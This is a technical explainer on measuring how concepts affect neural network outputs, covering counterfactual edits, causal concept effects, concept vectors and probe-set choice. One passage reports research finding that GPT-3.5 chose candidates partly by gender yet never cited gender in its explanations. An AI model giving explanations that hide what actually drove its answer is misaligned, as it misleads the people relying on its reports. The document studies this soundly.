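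Setting the concept matters because concepts tend to occur together. Suppose a model ignores the food and predicts 4 stars for every restaurant review that praises the service and 2 stars for every other review. If the service is praised in 80% of the reviews that praise the food and in 20% of those that criticise it, the model's average predictions for the two groups are 3.6 and 2.4 stars. The difference of 1.2 stars comes entirely from the service. Rewriting each review so that only the opinion of the food changes gives the correct effect of 0 stars.

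Positive and negative individual effects cancel in the causal concept effect, just as sensitivities do in their mean. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds up the absolute changes in probability over all classes and averages these sums over the inputs. It calls the result concept sensitivity, but *absolute effect* is a clearer name because the result is a change in probability, not a rate. The absolute effect counts every shift twice, because the probability that one class loses goes to the others. Moving 0.3 from one class to another gives an absolute effect of 0.6, and the maximum is 2.

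### Probability and log-odds

The choice between probabilities and log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), can decide which of two effects is larger.

| Change in the output | Fall in probability | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.65 |
| 0.60 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 0.9999 to 0.999 | 0.0009 | 2.30 |

A fall in probability from 0.60 to 0.50 is more than twice as large as a fall from 0.99 to 0.95, but in log-odds it is only about a quarter as large. Log-odds reflect the relative growth in the combined probability of the other answers, which grows fivefold in the fall from 0.99 to 0.95 (from 0.01 to 0.05) but only by a quarter in the fall from 0.60 to 0.50 (from 0.40 to 0.50).

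Log-odds remain the better default for comparing networks that differ in confidence. But as the last row shows, a change too small to matter in practice can be larger in log-odds than both of the others. A few near-certain inputs can therefore dominate an average, and at a probability of exactly 0 or 1 the log-odds are infinite. Log-odds also don't fully remove differences in confidence. Doubling all the logits of a two-class network leaves every decision unchanged but doubles every effect in log-odds. If the two scales rank two networks differently, the ranking depends on confidence.

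### Making the changed inputs

Abraham and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 restaurant reviews from OpenTable so that the food, service, ambiance or noise became good, bad or unmentioned and everything else stayed the same. For example, a worker might change praise for the lobster to criticism but keep the praise for the decor and the complaint about a rude waiter. The resulting dataset, CEBaB, contains 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled the concepts in each text, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. Of the edits with a majority label, 99% had the label the editor intended.

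Photographs are harder to edit by hand. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses two models to make the edits. StyleGAN is an image generator whose internal settings control features of the picture, and CLIP represents texts and images as vectors in a common space. Subtracting CLIP's vector for "a face" from its vector for "a face with eyeglasses" gives a direction for eyeglasses, which the program translates into a change in StyleGAN's settings. For each image, the program then searches for the edit strength that moves the classifier's answer furthest from the original. The search also penalises changes to the image's overall structure and to the attribute the classifier is supposed to recognise. The score is the absolute change in the classifier's probability at the strength found, averaged over the images.

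Luo and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with a known fault. They trained one to judge age from 10,000 photographs of young people with a fringe, 10,000 of older people without one, and only 100 of each of the other two combinations. The fringe correctly received the highest score. However, all their classifiers were ResNet50 networks, and the method needs to change before it can compare architectures. The search finds a different edit for each classifier, so two networks can get the same score on different images. A fair comparison would use the same edited images for all the networks. Luo and colleagues also normalise the scores before plotting them, which makes it harder to compare their overall level between classifiers.

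Language models can edit text much more cheaply than crowdworkers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one of them removed or replaced. When a question was about two people, the replacement usually swapped a property between them, such as their genders. The model under study then answered each version 50 times.

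Fifty answers give a rough estimate of a probability, and if all fifty are the same, the estimated log-odds are infinite. Matton and colleagues therefore fit a regression to all the questions at once. For each answer y other than a reference answer b, the model is

ln[P(y)/P(b)] = α + βI,

where I is 1 for the edited question and 0 for the original, so β is the effect of the edit in log-odds. Concepts in the same category, such as a person's identity, share an assumption about how large β tends to be, but not about its sign. A strong effect of gender in several questions thus makes the regression readier to accept a strong effect of race in another. This makes the estimates more stable, but they are no longer independent, which matters to anyone who wants to compare gender with race. The regression also assumes that α is probably close to zero, which pulls near-certain answers towards even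 odds.

Matton and colleagues use the fitted probabilities to compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all answers of P′(y) ln[P′(y)/P(y)], where P′ is the probability for the edited question and P is the probability for the original. The divergence is 0 when the edit leaves the probabilities unchanged. It is never negative, so it doesn't show whether an answer became more or less likely. For the first two rows of the table above, it is 0.041 and 0.020, so the first change is larger, as it is in log-odds. Exchanging P and P′ gives 0.025 and 0.020, so analysts comparing results need to use the same order.

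Toker and colleagues generate both versions of a text from an explicit causal graph instead of editing an existing text. The graph specifies how each concept depends on other concepts and on random noise. GPT-4o writes a text from the resulting concept values, a template for the structure, and a persona with details such as hobbies and motivations. To produce the counterfactual, they keep the noise, template and persona of the original, set one concept to a new value, recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again. They have GPT-4o always use its most probable next word, because random choices often produced an entirely new story, which would have differed from the original in far more than the concept.

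They built three datasets in this way. In the first, a personnel officer interviews a nurse, and the model predicts whether the nurse will experience verbal violence, physical violence or neither at work. In the second, the model diagnoses migraine, sinusitis or influenza from patients' posts. In the third, the model grades job applicants from their personal statements. The texts average between 311 and 351 words, and the test sets contain 1,317, 932 and 998 pairs.

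### Total and direct effects

In one of the interview pairs, the intervention changes the nurse from a man to a woman. The nurse's department also changes, from psychiatry to intensive care, because department depends on gender in the causal graph. The difference between the model's two predictions is therefore the *total effect* of gender, which includes its influence through other concepts. The *direct effect* is the change in the prediction when gender changes and every other concept stays the same.

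The equations behind the interviews show how far apart the two can be. Before rounding to a whole number, the level of violence is

0.5 × (gender + department) − 0.2 × (age + race + licence + tenure + seniority) + 0.8 + noise.

Changing gender from 0 (female) to 1 (male) directly adds 0.5. It also raises the department's number by 0.5 on average, which adds 0.25, and raises licence and seniority by 0.3 and 0.19, which subtracts about 0.1. The total effect is about 0.65. Race has a number from 0 to 3, an arbitrary device of the simulation, and each step directly subtracts 0.2. But each step also raises the department's number by 0.4, which adds 0.2 and cancels the direct effect. Only the influence through licence and seniority remains, about −0.1. (These sums ignore the rounding of the individual concepts.)

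The nurse's race would therefore still have a total effect on a model that read only the department. Whether that counts as dependence on race varies with the question being asked. The direct effect measures whether a hiring model reacts to the statement that an applicant is a woman, while the total effect measures how its decisions would differ if the applicants' gender, and everything that follows from it, were different. Matton and colleagues chose direct effects, and the edits in CEBaB are meant to capture them too, since the workers had to leave the other concepts unchanged. Comparing a direct effect for one network with a total effect for another would be invalid, even if both are called the causal concept effect.

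### Concept scores against measured effects

Researchers can also use measured effects to test the scores computed from activations, which take less work to obtain. Abraham and colleagues trained four language models to predict the star rating of a review: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a text word by word. They compared the measured individual effects with the estimates of six methods. Three of these use activations without retraining the network. An adapted form of TCAV gives the sensitivity of each class, ConceptSHAP divides credit for the prediction among the concepts, and INLP erases the concept from the activations. A fourth method, CausaLM, trains a new version of the language model without the concept. The other two need only the model's predictions: one subtracts the average predictions for reviews with different values of the concept, and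 the S-Learner fits a simple model that predicts the output from all the concept labels.

The baseline is very simple. To estimate the effect of making the food bad, it looks for another real review in which the food is bad and the other concepts are the same, then subtracts the model's output for the original review from its output for the matching review.

The table gives the average errors for BERT with five star classes, where lower is better. The cosine error compares only the directions of the estimated and measured effects, the size error only their lengths, and the Euclidean distance depends on both.

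| Method | Cosine error | Size error | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching review (baseline) | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Difference of average predictions | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV sensitivities | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random estimate | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

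Most methods did not beat the baseline. The S-Learner beat it in Euclidean distance, and INLP roughly matched it in both cosine error and Euclidean distance, but no method estimated the size of the effects more accurately than the baseline did.

The result for TCAV looks worse than it is. A sensitivity is a rate per unit of activation, so its size need not match a change in probability. TCAV also receives no information about whether the food goes from bad to good or from good to bad. If it gives the same estimate for a change and its reverse, the cosine errors of the two average exactly 1 however good the concept vector is, so the test can't distinguish a good vector used without a direction from a useless one.

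INLP's error also varied between models, which is more worrying for comparisons between architectures. Its cosine error was 0.59 for BERT and 0.58 for RoBERTa, but 0.74 for the LSTM and 1.00 for GPT-2, which is no better than chance. An analyst who compared INLP's estimates for BERT and GPT-2 would mostly be comparing how well INLP works on each model. The baseline, which uses only inputs and outputs, had an error between 0.59 and 0.64 for all four models.

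Toker and colleagues kept the error measure from CEBaB, averaging its three distances into a single *error distance*, and added a measure that doesn't depend on a score's units. *Order-faithfulness* compares two concept changes on the same input, separately for each class. It is the share of comparisons in which the explanation ranks the two changes in the same order as their measured effects, from most positive to least. If changing gender raises the probability of "physical violence" by 0.3 and changing age raises it by 0.1, scores of 5 and 2 count as correct, and so do scores of 500 and 200.

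The best method in LIBERTy was again a search for similar texts, using a language model trained on the same prediction task. It reached an average error distance of 0.34 and an order-faithfulness of 0.74. Counterfactuals written by another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did worse, at 0.55 and 0.49, although the same approach had beaten matching on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the reference texts were made. People and language models both make small edits, so model-written edits resemble the human ones in CEBaB, whereas LIBERTy's references follow the causal graph. Part of the disagreement may therefore reflect the difference between direct and total effects rather than the quality of the counterfactuals. Including information about the other concepts in Gemini's prompt helped a little, but the best such prompt still had an error distance of 0.54 on the personal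 statements, compared with about 0.28 for matching with the same three models.

They also ranked whole concepts by their average effects and tested whether each method reproduced the ranking. ConceptSHAP, using concept vectors from linear classifiers, put 44% of the pairs of concepts in the right order for the interviews, 33% for the diagnoses and 45% for the personal statements, all below the 50% that a random ranking would average. However, ConceptSHAP measures how much a concept contributes to accuracy, which is not quite the same as its effect on the output.

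### Measured effects in several language models

LIBERTy covers five models. Toker and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) on the generated texts, and gave Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and GPT-4o only instructions. The table gives the absolute effects of selected concepts. The last row gives the effect on the correct label, computed from the causal graph. A trained model should match this effect if it has learned the simulated relationships.

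| Model | Interviews: race | Gender | Age | Department | Statements: race | Gender | Age | Education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.350 | 1.192 | 0.758 | 0.595 | 0.715 | 0.432 | 0.613 | 1.297 |
| T5 | 0.421 | 0.743 | 0.512 | 0.569 | 0.742 | 0.398 | 0.513 | 1.143 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.691 | 1.314 | 1.045 | 1.308 | 0.522 | 0.361 | 0.503 | 0.799 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.224 | 0.227 | 0.226 | 0.227 | 0.374 | 0.283 | 0.397 | 0.437 |
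| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.594 | 0.300 | 1.203 | 0.417 | 0.208 | 0.355 | 0.679 |
| Correct label | 0.484 | 1.271 | 1.154 | 1.232 | 0.636 | 0.369 | 0.913 | 1.357 |

Toker and colleagues conclude that proprietary language models respond much less to demographic concepts, probably because their developers trained them to. The results for the personal statements are consistent with this conclusion, since gender and age affect GPT-4o the least of the five models, even though it was instructed to consider demographic information. But GPT-4o is the only proprietary model in the test, and it dates from 2024, several generations ago, so we can't assume the result holds for current models.

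The interviews fit the conclusion less well. In them, changing race affects GPT-4o more than any other model, and much more than it affects the correct label. This total effect could come from the department, because changing race often changes the department, and GPT-4o responds strongly to the department. Similarly, the effect of gender on GPT-4o might be even smaller if the department stayed fixed. Only measuring direct effects, which hold the department fixed, could settle either point.

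In the interviews, Llama's effects are low for all seven concepts (0.208 to 0.227), not only the demographic ones. This suggests that its output changes slightly whenever the text is rewritten, rather than depending on particular concepts. Its probabilities may also change little in general, and comparing the effects in log-odds would help to check this.

Toker and colleagues judge Qwen to be the trained model most faithful to the causal graph. This holds for the interviews, where the effects of changing a concept on Qwen's output differ from the effects on the correct label by an average of 0.10 across all seven concepts, compared with 0.23 for DeBERTa. For the eight concepts in the personal statements, DeBERTa is slightly closer, with a difference of 0.18 compared with 0.22 for Qwen.

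Matton and colleagues found much larger effects of demographic concepts in GPT-4o. They compared it with GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier, on 30 questions from a test of social bias. Most of the questions don't contain enough information to answer them. The table gives the divergences for five questions.

| Question | Concept changed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
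|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which volunteer is incompetent? | Wealth | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Who acted calmly after the party? | Gender | 0.07 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Which office worker is productive? | Physical ability | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Who was trying to buy drugs? | Race and gender | 0.06 | 1.24 | 0.02 |
| Who stayed in the car? | The people's actions | 3.14 | 3.88 | 2.85 |

The model that depends most on identity varies by question, so a ranking based on a single question would be misleading. In the last question, which has a clear answer in the text, all three models depended heavily on the people's actions and hardly at all on their names (divergences of 0.04 or less).

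A large effect in the other questions does not necessarily indicate prejudice. In the question about drugs, a Black man fidgets with his pockets and a White woman asks about prices. GPT-4o mostly declined to choose and picked the person asking about prices only 8% of the time. When the edit removed race and gender, it picked the person asking about prices 95% of the time, so much of the divergence comes from caution when demographic information is present. But when the edit swapped the two identities, so that the Black man asked about prices, the probability of picking the person asking about prices more than tripled, which suggests bias. A divergence averaged over both edits mixes caution with bias. Comparisons of models for bias should therefore report the swaps separately, with the direction of the change.

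Matton and colleagues mainly wanted to compare these effects with the models' own explanations. In a simpler example, GPT-3.5 chose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a job as a nurse. It preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, it preferred the 54-year-old, now the woman, in 70%. It never mentioned gender as a reason. Over the 30 questions, the correlation between a concept's effect and how often the explanations cited it was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o), so the order of the three is uncertain.

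### Edits that change more than the concept

Even careful human editors can change more than the intended concept. One pair in CEBaB consists of "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the same sentence with "loved". Workers labelled the ambiance as negative in the "hated" version and unmentioned in the "loved" version, so the pair counts as removing a complaint about the ambiance. The majority rating rises from one star to five, but the edit reverses the writer's whole opinion. A model that responds correctly to this edit will therefore appear to depend very strongly on ambiance.

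Such pairs affect the results of every model tested on them, but not equally, because models respond differently to whatever else has changed. In 176 cases, two workers independently made the same edit to the same review, and the majority ratings of their two versions mostly differed by at most one star. That is reassuring for averages over hundreds of pairs, but one star is about as large as the average effect of changing bad service to good, which is 0.98 stars.

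Language models make similar mistakes. When Matton and colleagues asked GPT-4o to change the races of the two people in the question about drugs, it also changed their genders. The researchers noticed this and renamed the concept "social identities", which is why the table above lists race and gender together. The divergence for gender alone was 0.51, so the figure of 1.24 doesn't measure the effect of race alone.

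Luo and colleagues checked for unwanted changes by using CLIP to score each attribute before and after an edit, and found that the intended attribute changed most. But CLIP had also supplied the direction of the edit, so if it confused two attributes, the error could affect both the edit and the check and go unnoticed. A separate model or human labels would be a stronger check.

An edit can also leave traces unrelated to any concept. When Luo and colleagues asked two groups of people to tell edited images from real ones, the groups judged 62% and 72% of the faces correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With animals, they did no better than guessing. If people can recognise edited faces, a classifier may react to the same traces, and some architectures may be more affected than others.

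An edit can also change too little, which makes effects look smaller. Readers found 98% of the intended concept values in LIBERTy's interviews and all of them in the patients' posts, but only 85% in the personal statements. Toker and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o filtered out socially sensitive details. If so, some changes to race or gender are missing from the text, and all five models would appear less dependent on these concepts than they are.

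Absolute effects are also distorted because random changes in the output can't cancel out. A model that reacts slightly to every change of wording will have a positive absolute effect for every concept, as Llama may have had in the interviews. An analyst can measure this distortion by paraphrasing the inputs without changing any concept and computing the same score. The paraphrases should alter about as much of the text as the real edits do, and the edits in CEBaB often altered more than half.

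## Giving every network the same concept test

Measuring a concept's effect requires only a network's inputs and outputs, but locating where in the network the concept matters requires a concept vector. That vector depends on both the network and the probe set, the labelled examples used to compute it. If an analyst computes the vector for stripes from different photographs for each of two networks, the scores can differ even when the networks are identical. A fair comparison therefore uses the same probe set for every network.

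The preprocessing may still have to differ between networks, because each image network requires a particular resolution and colour scaling, and the wrong ones can reduce its accuracy for reasons unrelated to the concept. The analyst should crop each photograph once, so that every network receives the same part of the scene, and then resize and scale it for each network. If thin stripes blur into grey at one network's resolution, those photographs can't test stripes in that network, and the analyst should remove them from the test for every network. For each network, examples with and without the concept also need the same preprocessing. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) points out that an earlier method compares resized patches of images with complete random images, so its scores may reflect the resizing.

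The analyst also needs held-out examples that are not used to compute the vector. Accuracy on the examples used to compute it means little in a wide layer. *Probing the Probes* reports perfect separation of those examples for all 148 of its concepts. Only accuracy on held-out examples shows that a concept is recoverable. Photographs of the same person or scene should be on the same side of the split, and no held-out example should come from the training data of any network in the comparison.

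Testing every network with the same number of examples doesn't guarantee equally reliable concept vectors. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) applied one test to four convolutional networks and a vision transformer, and the results took more examples to stabilize in some settings than in others. The probe set should be large enough for the network that needs the most examples.

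### Necktie compared with what?

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits labeled for 40 attributes. Most of the people wearing neckties in it are men, and many have beards. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, computed a difference of means for "necktie" inside an image generator and added it to the encodings of faces. The new portraits had neckties, but some also gained a mustache and eyeglasses.

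A simple model shows where the extra attributes come from. Suppose that each attribute k adds a fixed vector e_k to the activation. The difference of means is then

d = Σ (p_k − q_k) e_k,

where p_k is the share of the examples with the concept that have attribute k, and q_k is the share of the examples without the concept that have it. The gap effect is the same sum with each e_k replaced by that attribute's effect on the logit. An attribute cancels out if it is equally common in both groups.

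Suppose two networks each have a class "office worker". In network A, a necktie raises the class's logit by 2 and nothing else affects it. In network B, a necktie raises the logit by 1, a face by 0.5 and a man by 1. The examples with the concept are all portraits of people wearing neckties, and 95% of them are men. The table gives the gap effect of "necktie" for three choices of negatives (the examples without the concept).

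| Negatives | Share with a face | Share with a man | Gap effect in A | Gap effect in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | 10% | 5% | 2 | 2.35 |
| Portraits without a necktie | 100% | 40% | 2 | 1.55 |
| Portraits without a necktie, mostly men | 100% | 95% | 2 | 1 |

B appears to depend on neckties more than A does when the negatives are random photographs, the usual choice since Kim and colleagues. It depends on them half as much as A does when the negatives are the matched portraits. The figure of 2.35 correctly describes how B's logit differs between portraits of necktie wearers and ordinary photographs, but it doesn't measure how much B depends on neckties. Using the same unsuitable negatives for both networks doesn't make the comparison fair, because the error depends on how each network responds to faces and men.

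For text, an analyst can write pairs that differ only in the concept. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) adds 23 concepts to an earlier list of 27, with 50 pairs for each, and keeps properties such as word frequency constant within each pair. Photographs rarely come in such pairs. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) notes that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width, so it pairs images to minimize the total distance between their activations. When comparing networks, the analyst should match the images once, using labels or a network outside the comparison, because matching them separately in each network would produce different pairs.

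A difference of means doesn't need exact pairs, since the formula only requires equal shares. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026) uses the same principle to test whether vision-language models can infer a concept from examples. If the positive example is a camel with a certain texture and pattern, the concept could be the shape, the texture or the pattern. A rabbit with the same texture and pattern, labelled as a negative, shows that the concept is the shape. Two negatives can also show this together if one shares only the texture and the other only the pattern. With the positive example alone or the negatives alone, no model scored above 0.58, where guessing gives 0.5.

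The most important attribute to balance is the class whose logit the analyst is studying. If rulers appear mostly in photographs of malignant skin lesions, for example, comparing photographs with and without rulers also compares malignant with benign lesions, so every accurate network will seem to depend on rulers. Pfau and colleagues therefore require equal numbers of examples from each class. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) takes the examples with and without the concept from a single class when the concept is a suspected shortcut.

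### One network, two explanations

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much the probe set matters by explaining the same network with two different ones. The network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The probe sets were ADE20k, with 19,733 labelled images, and Pascal, with 10,103.

One method predicts the network's output from the concept labels and lists the concepts with the largest weights. For the class "hockey arena", the list from ADE20k included grandstand, goal and ice rink, while the list from Pascal consisted of plaything and road. Another method labels single neurons with the concept that activates them most. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two datasets. One was labeled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

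Ramaswamy and colleagues also computed concept vectors from ADE20k and Pascal for 32 concepts that both datasets contain. The vectors classified images well, with an average AUC of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. (AUC is the probability that an image with the concept scores higher than one without it.) Yet the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". The researchers suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets' content differs. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images.

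Some of the disagreement may be noise, since sampling errors lower the cosine similarity between vectors in a wide layer. Comparing vectors from two halves of ADE20k would provide a baseline. Even so, an analyst who had tested one copy of a network with ADE20k and another copy with Pascal could have reported a large difference between them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the network's training data. This advice is hard to follow when comparing two networks with different training data, since a set that resembles one network's data may not resemble the other's. Data from the setting where people will use the networks is a better choice for a comparison. If the ranking changes with a second probe set, the analyst should report both results.

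Their second finding is that concepts can be harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. They trained linear classifiers to recognise concepts from the activations of a ResNet18 and measured average precision, adjusted to make rare and common properties comparable. The median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. For a set of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts such as body parts and their colours, and 65.9% for the species. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, and the five concepts with the largest weights in its explanation all scored lower. These included "toilet" at 39.9%, "shower" at less than half the class's score, and "screen door", the lowest, at 9.6%.

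One proposed test is that an explanation should only use concepts that are easier to learn than the class. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than screen doors, it probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by first finding a screen door. But a network can combine several signs that are unreliable alone, so a concept that is hard to learn may still influence the output. The test also favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on existing activations. If a concept is hard to recover from the activations, that is still a good reason to distrust its concept vector.

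Later work showed that changing only the negatives can alter a vector's meaning. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied a melanoma classifier with medical concepts such as regular and irregular vascular structures. The concept classifiers for these structures reached only 50 to 65% accuracy when the negatives were random lesion photographs, and 60 to 75% when they were photographs in which doctors had marked the feature as absent. But with the doctor-marked negatives, the vector for regular structures was more similar to the vector for irregular structures (cosine 0.11) than to any other concept's vector, although the two concepts have opposite meanings.

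Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared negatives are the cause. By the formula above, both vectors contain "vascular structures are present", because the negatives have none. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors gave meaningful TCAV scores for the medical concepts. An analyst could isolate regularity by using the irregular structures as negatives for the regular ones. Similarly, *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) tests whether a neuron responds to golden retrievers by using images of related concepts, such as other dog breeds, because images of other animals can't distinguish a golden retriever neuron from a pembroke neuron. For a concept vector, however, such negatives remove whatever all dogs have in common, so they would be wrong for the concept "dog".

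### Accurate vectors that miss the concept

A classifier can be accurate on held-out examples and still have these problems, because those examples usually share the biases of the rest of the probe set. *Probing the Probes* tests this on a late layer of ResNet50, using 148 kinds of object, such as horses and cars, as concepts. For each concept, it trains a classifier on 50 images with the object and 50 without it.

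The researchers then collected images without horses that the horse classifier wrongly accepted, and trained a second classifier to separate these from other images without horses. Averaged over all the concepts, classifiers trained this way, without any examples of the real object, still recognised it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. The average cosine between the two vectors for a concept was 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet".

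The researchers conclude that ordinary concept vectors rely heavily on features that merely accompany the object. The experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the first classifier selected the examples for the second. Even a vector that represented only horses would accept some images by mistake, such as pictures of similar animals, and a classifier trained on those mistakes would partly recover the original vector. The result does show that a classifier trained without any examples of the concept can be accurate.

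*Hard accuracy* gives more direct evidence. It measures accuracy after the researchers replace the background of each test image with a random image that lacks the concept. A second measure, the *segmentation score*, is the share of the positive contributions to the classifier's output that comes from positions on the object. The table includes a third kind of vector, which the researchers fitted to the objects' outlines. In the last three rows, the vector has the same weights at every position in the image.

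| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier normal | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Fitted to outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
| Classifier normal, same weights everywhere | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Difference of means, same weights everywhere | 0.823 | 0.539 | 0.155 |
| Fitted to outlines, same weights everywhere | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

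With new backgrounds, the two usual kinds of vector do little better than guessing. Some of the drop may occur because the edited images look artificial, but the vectors fitted to outlines lose far less accuracy on the same images. More examples help the classifier normal but not the difference of means, because if a feature accompanies the concept in 99 of 100 examples, the one exception barely changes the mean. The gap effect uses the difference of means, so its meaning depends on balanced negatives rather than on a large probe set.

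The third measure, *augmentation robustness*, applies a change that leaves the concept intact, such as flipping the image or replacing the background. If Δ is the resulting change in the activation and v is the concept vector at length one, then

R = 1 − average of |v · Δ| / |Δ|.

An R of 1 means that none of the change lies along the concept vector. The classifier normal scores 0.989 for flips and 0.938 for new backgrounds, but in a layer of 100,000 numbers, even a random direction would score about 0.997, because it is nearly perpendicular to any given change. R is therefore useful for comparing vectors within one layer, but not for showing that a vector represents the concept or for comparing layers of different widths.

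Testing the dog concept on all 1,000 ImageNet classes checks the vector against a known answer, because 117 of the classes are dog breeds. For photographs that contain dogs, moving along the vector raised the output for these breeds about 70% of the time, clearly more often than for most other classes. All the methods for computing the vector passed this test, even those with poor hard accuracy, so a vector that contains some background can still give sensible scores in an obvious case. Smaller peaks for classes such as primates suggest that the vectors also contained features common to many animals.

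Several late layers failed the test and showed no clear peak for dogs, although concepts generally become easier to read in later layers. The researchers attribute these failures to vectors that don't represent the concept well. An analyst who chose a layer by accuracy alone could have picked one of these layers.

### Concepts on the left and on the right

A convolutional layer produces a grid of positions, each with the same set of channels. Kim and colleagues flatten this grid into one long list, so the concept vector can give a channel a large weight on the left of the image and none on the right. Nicolson and colleagues call such a vector spatially dependent. They display it as a map of *spatial norms*, where each norm is the length of the part of the vector that belongs to one position.

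One test of the effect used artificial images of coloured shapes, with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the vector for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from that of random vectors. Unbiased examples don't fully prevent the problem. In a ResNet50, each choice of random negative examples produced a different uneven map for "striped", and only the average over many vectors was uniform.

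In the melanoma data, the vector for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe images made the vector more accurate, although the map stayed uneven. Flips are an easy remedy for concepts that don't depend on position, but they would destroy a concept such as "on the left".

The analyst can also average each channel over all positions, compute the gap d from the averages, and apply it equally at every position. In an invented example, a layer has one channel and two positions, left and right. The activation is 4 where stripes appear and 0 in plain areas. The logit is the left activation in network 1 and the sum of both activations in network 2. The table shows the gap effect when the stripes are on the same side in all striped examples.

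| Stripes in the probe set | Network 1, flattened | Network 1, averaged | Network 2, flattened | Network 2, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Right | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Flattening can make the networks seem to depend on stripes equally or very unequally, based on chance features of the probe set. Averaging removes this chance effect, but it also hides the fact that network 1 responds only to stripes on the left. If position could matter, the analyst should also compute a separate vector for each side.

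Vision transformers need more care. They represent an image as a list of *tokens*, one vector for each patch. Many also add a *class token* and compute the logits from it. *Maximizing the Position Embedding for Vision Transformers with Global Average Pooling* (2025) names CeiT and T2T-ViT as examples, while Swin Transformer and CPVT average the patch tokens instead, much as a ResNet averages its positions.

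The difference affects what an analyst can learn from a single position. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to recognise an image's class from one token at a time in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* In the higher layers, this worked well for ResNet50 and for a transformer that averages its tokens, but poorly for the patch tokens of a transformer with a class token, probably because each patch token still mainly represents its own patch.

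Averaging the patch tokens in every network does not test them equally, because this method fails at the output of the last layer of a transformer with a class token. There the logits depend only on the class token, so the gradient for every patch token is exactly zero. The concept's sensitivity would then be 0 even if the concept were perfectly readable from the patches and strongly affected the output through the class token. Using only the class token fails before the first layer, where that token is the same for every image.

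Keeping the two parts separate works at every depth. Let d_class be the concept gap in the class token and d_patch the gap in the average patch token. If g_class is the gradient for the class token and g_i the gradient for patch i, the gap effect is

g_class · d_class + (Σ g_i) · d_patch.

For a convolutional network or a transformer without a class token, the first term disappears and the sum runs over the positions or patches. In every design, the score then estimates how much the logit changes when the concept's average gap is added throughout the layer. Position can still affect the score in a transformer. Nicolson and colleagues found different scores for left and right in a ViT-B16, though the differences were much smaller than in ResNet50.

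Recoverability needs a similar adjustment because early layers of a ResNet have fewer channels than later ones, which could lower a classifier's accuracy after averaging over positions. Raghu and colleagues compensated by keeping several positions separate, so the classifier always received about as many numbers as it would from the final block. This improved accuracy only slightly, so simple averaging is usually good enough.

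### Which concepts to admit

Nicolson and colleagues focus on vectors with at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples. This threshold is a sensible default, but it excludes many ordinary objects. The classifiers in *Probing the Probes* averaged 81 to 85%, and the medical concepts in the melanoma study would all fall below it. Accuracy also depends on how difficult the negative examples are. A necktie classifier with 95% accuracy against random photographs may be worse than one with 85% accuracy against portraits of men in suits.

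A workable rule is to admit a concept only if its vector passes these checks in every network, at the layer under study:

- It reaches a fixed accuracy, such as 90%, on the same held-out examples with matched negatives.
- It stays clearly above chance when the concept appears without its usual company, such as horses indoors or women wearing neckties.
- It has the expected effect on a class that must depend on the concept, as "dog" does on dog breeds, if the networks have such a class.

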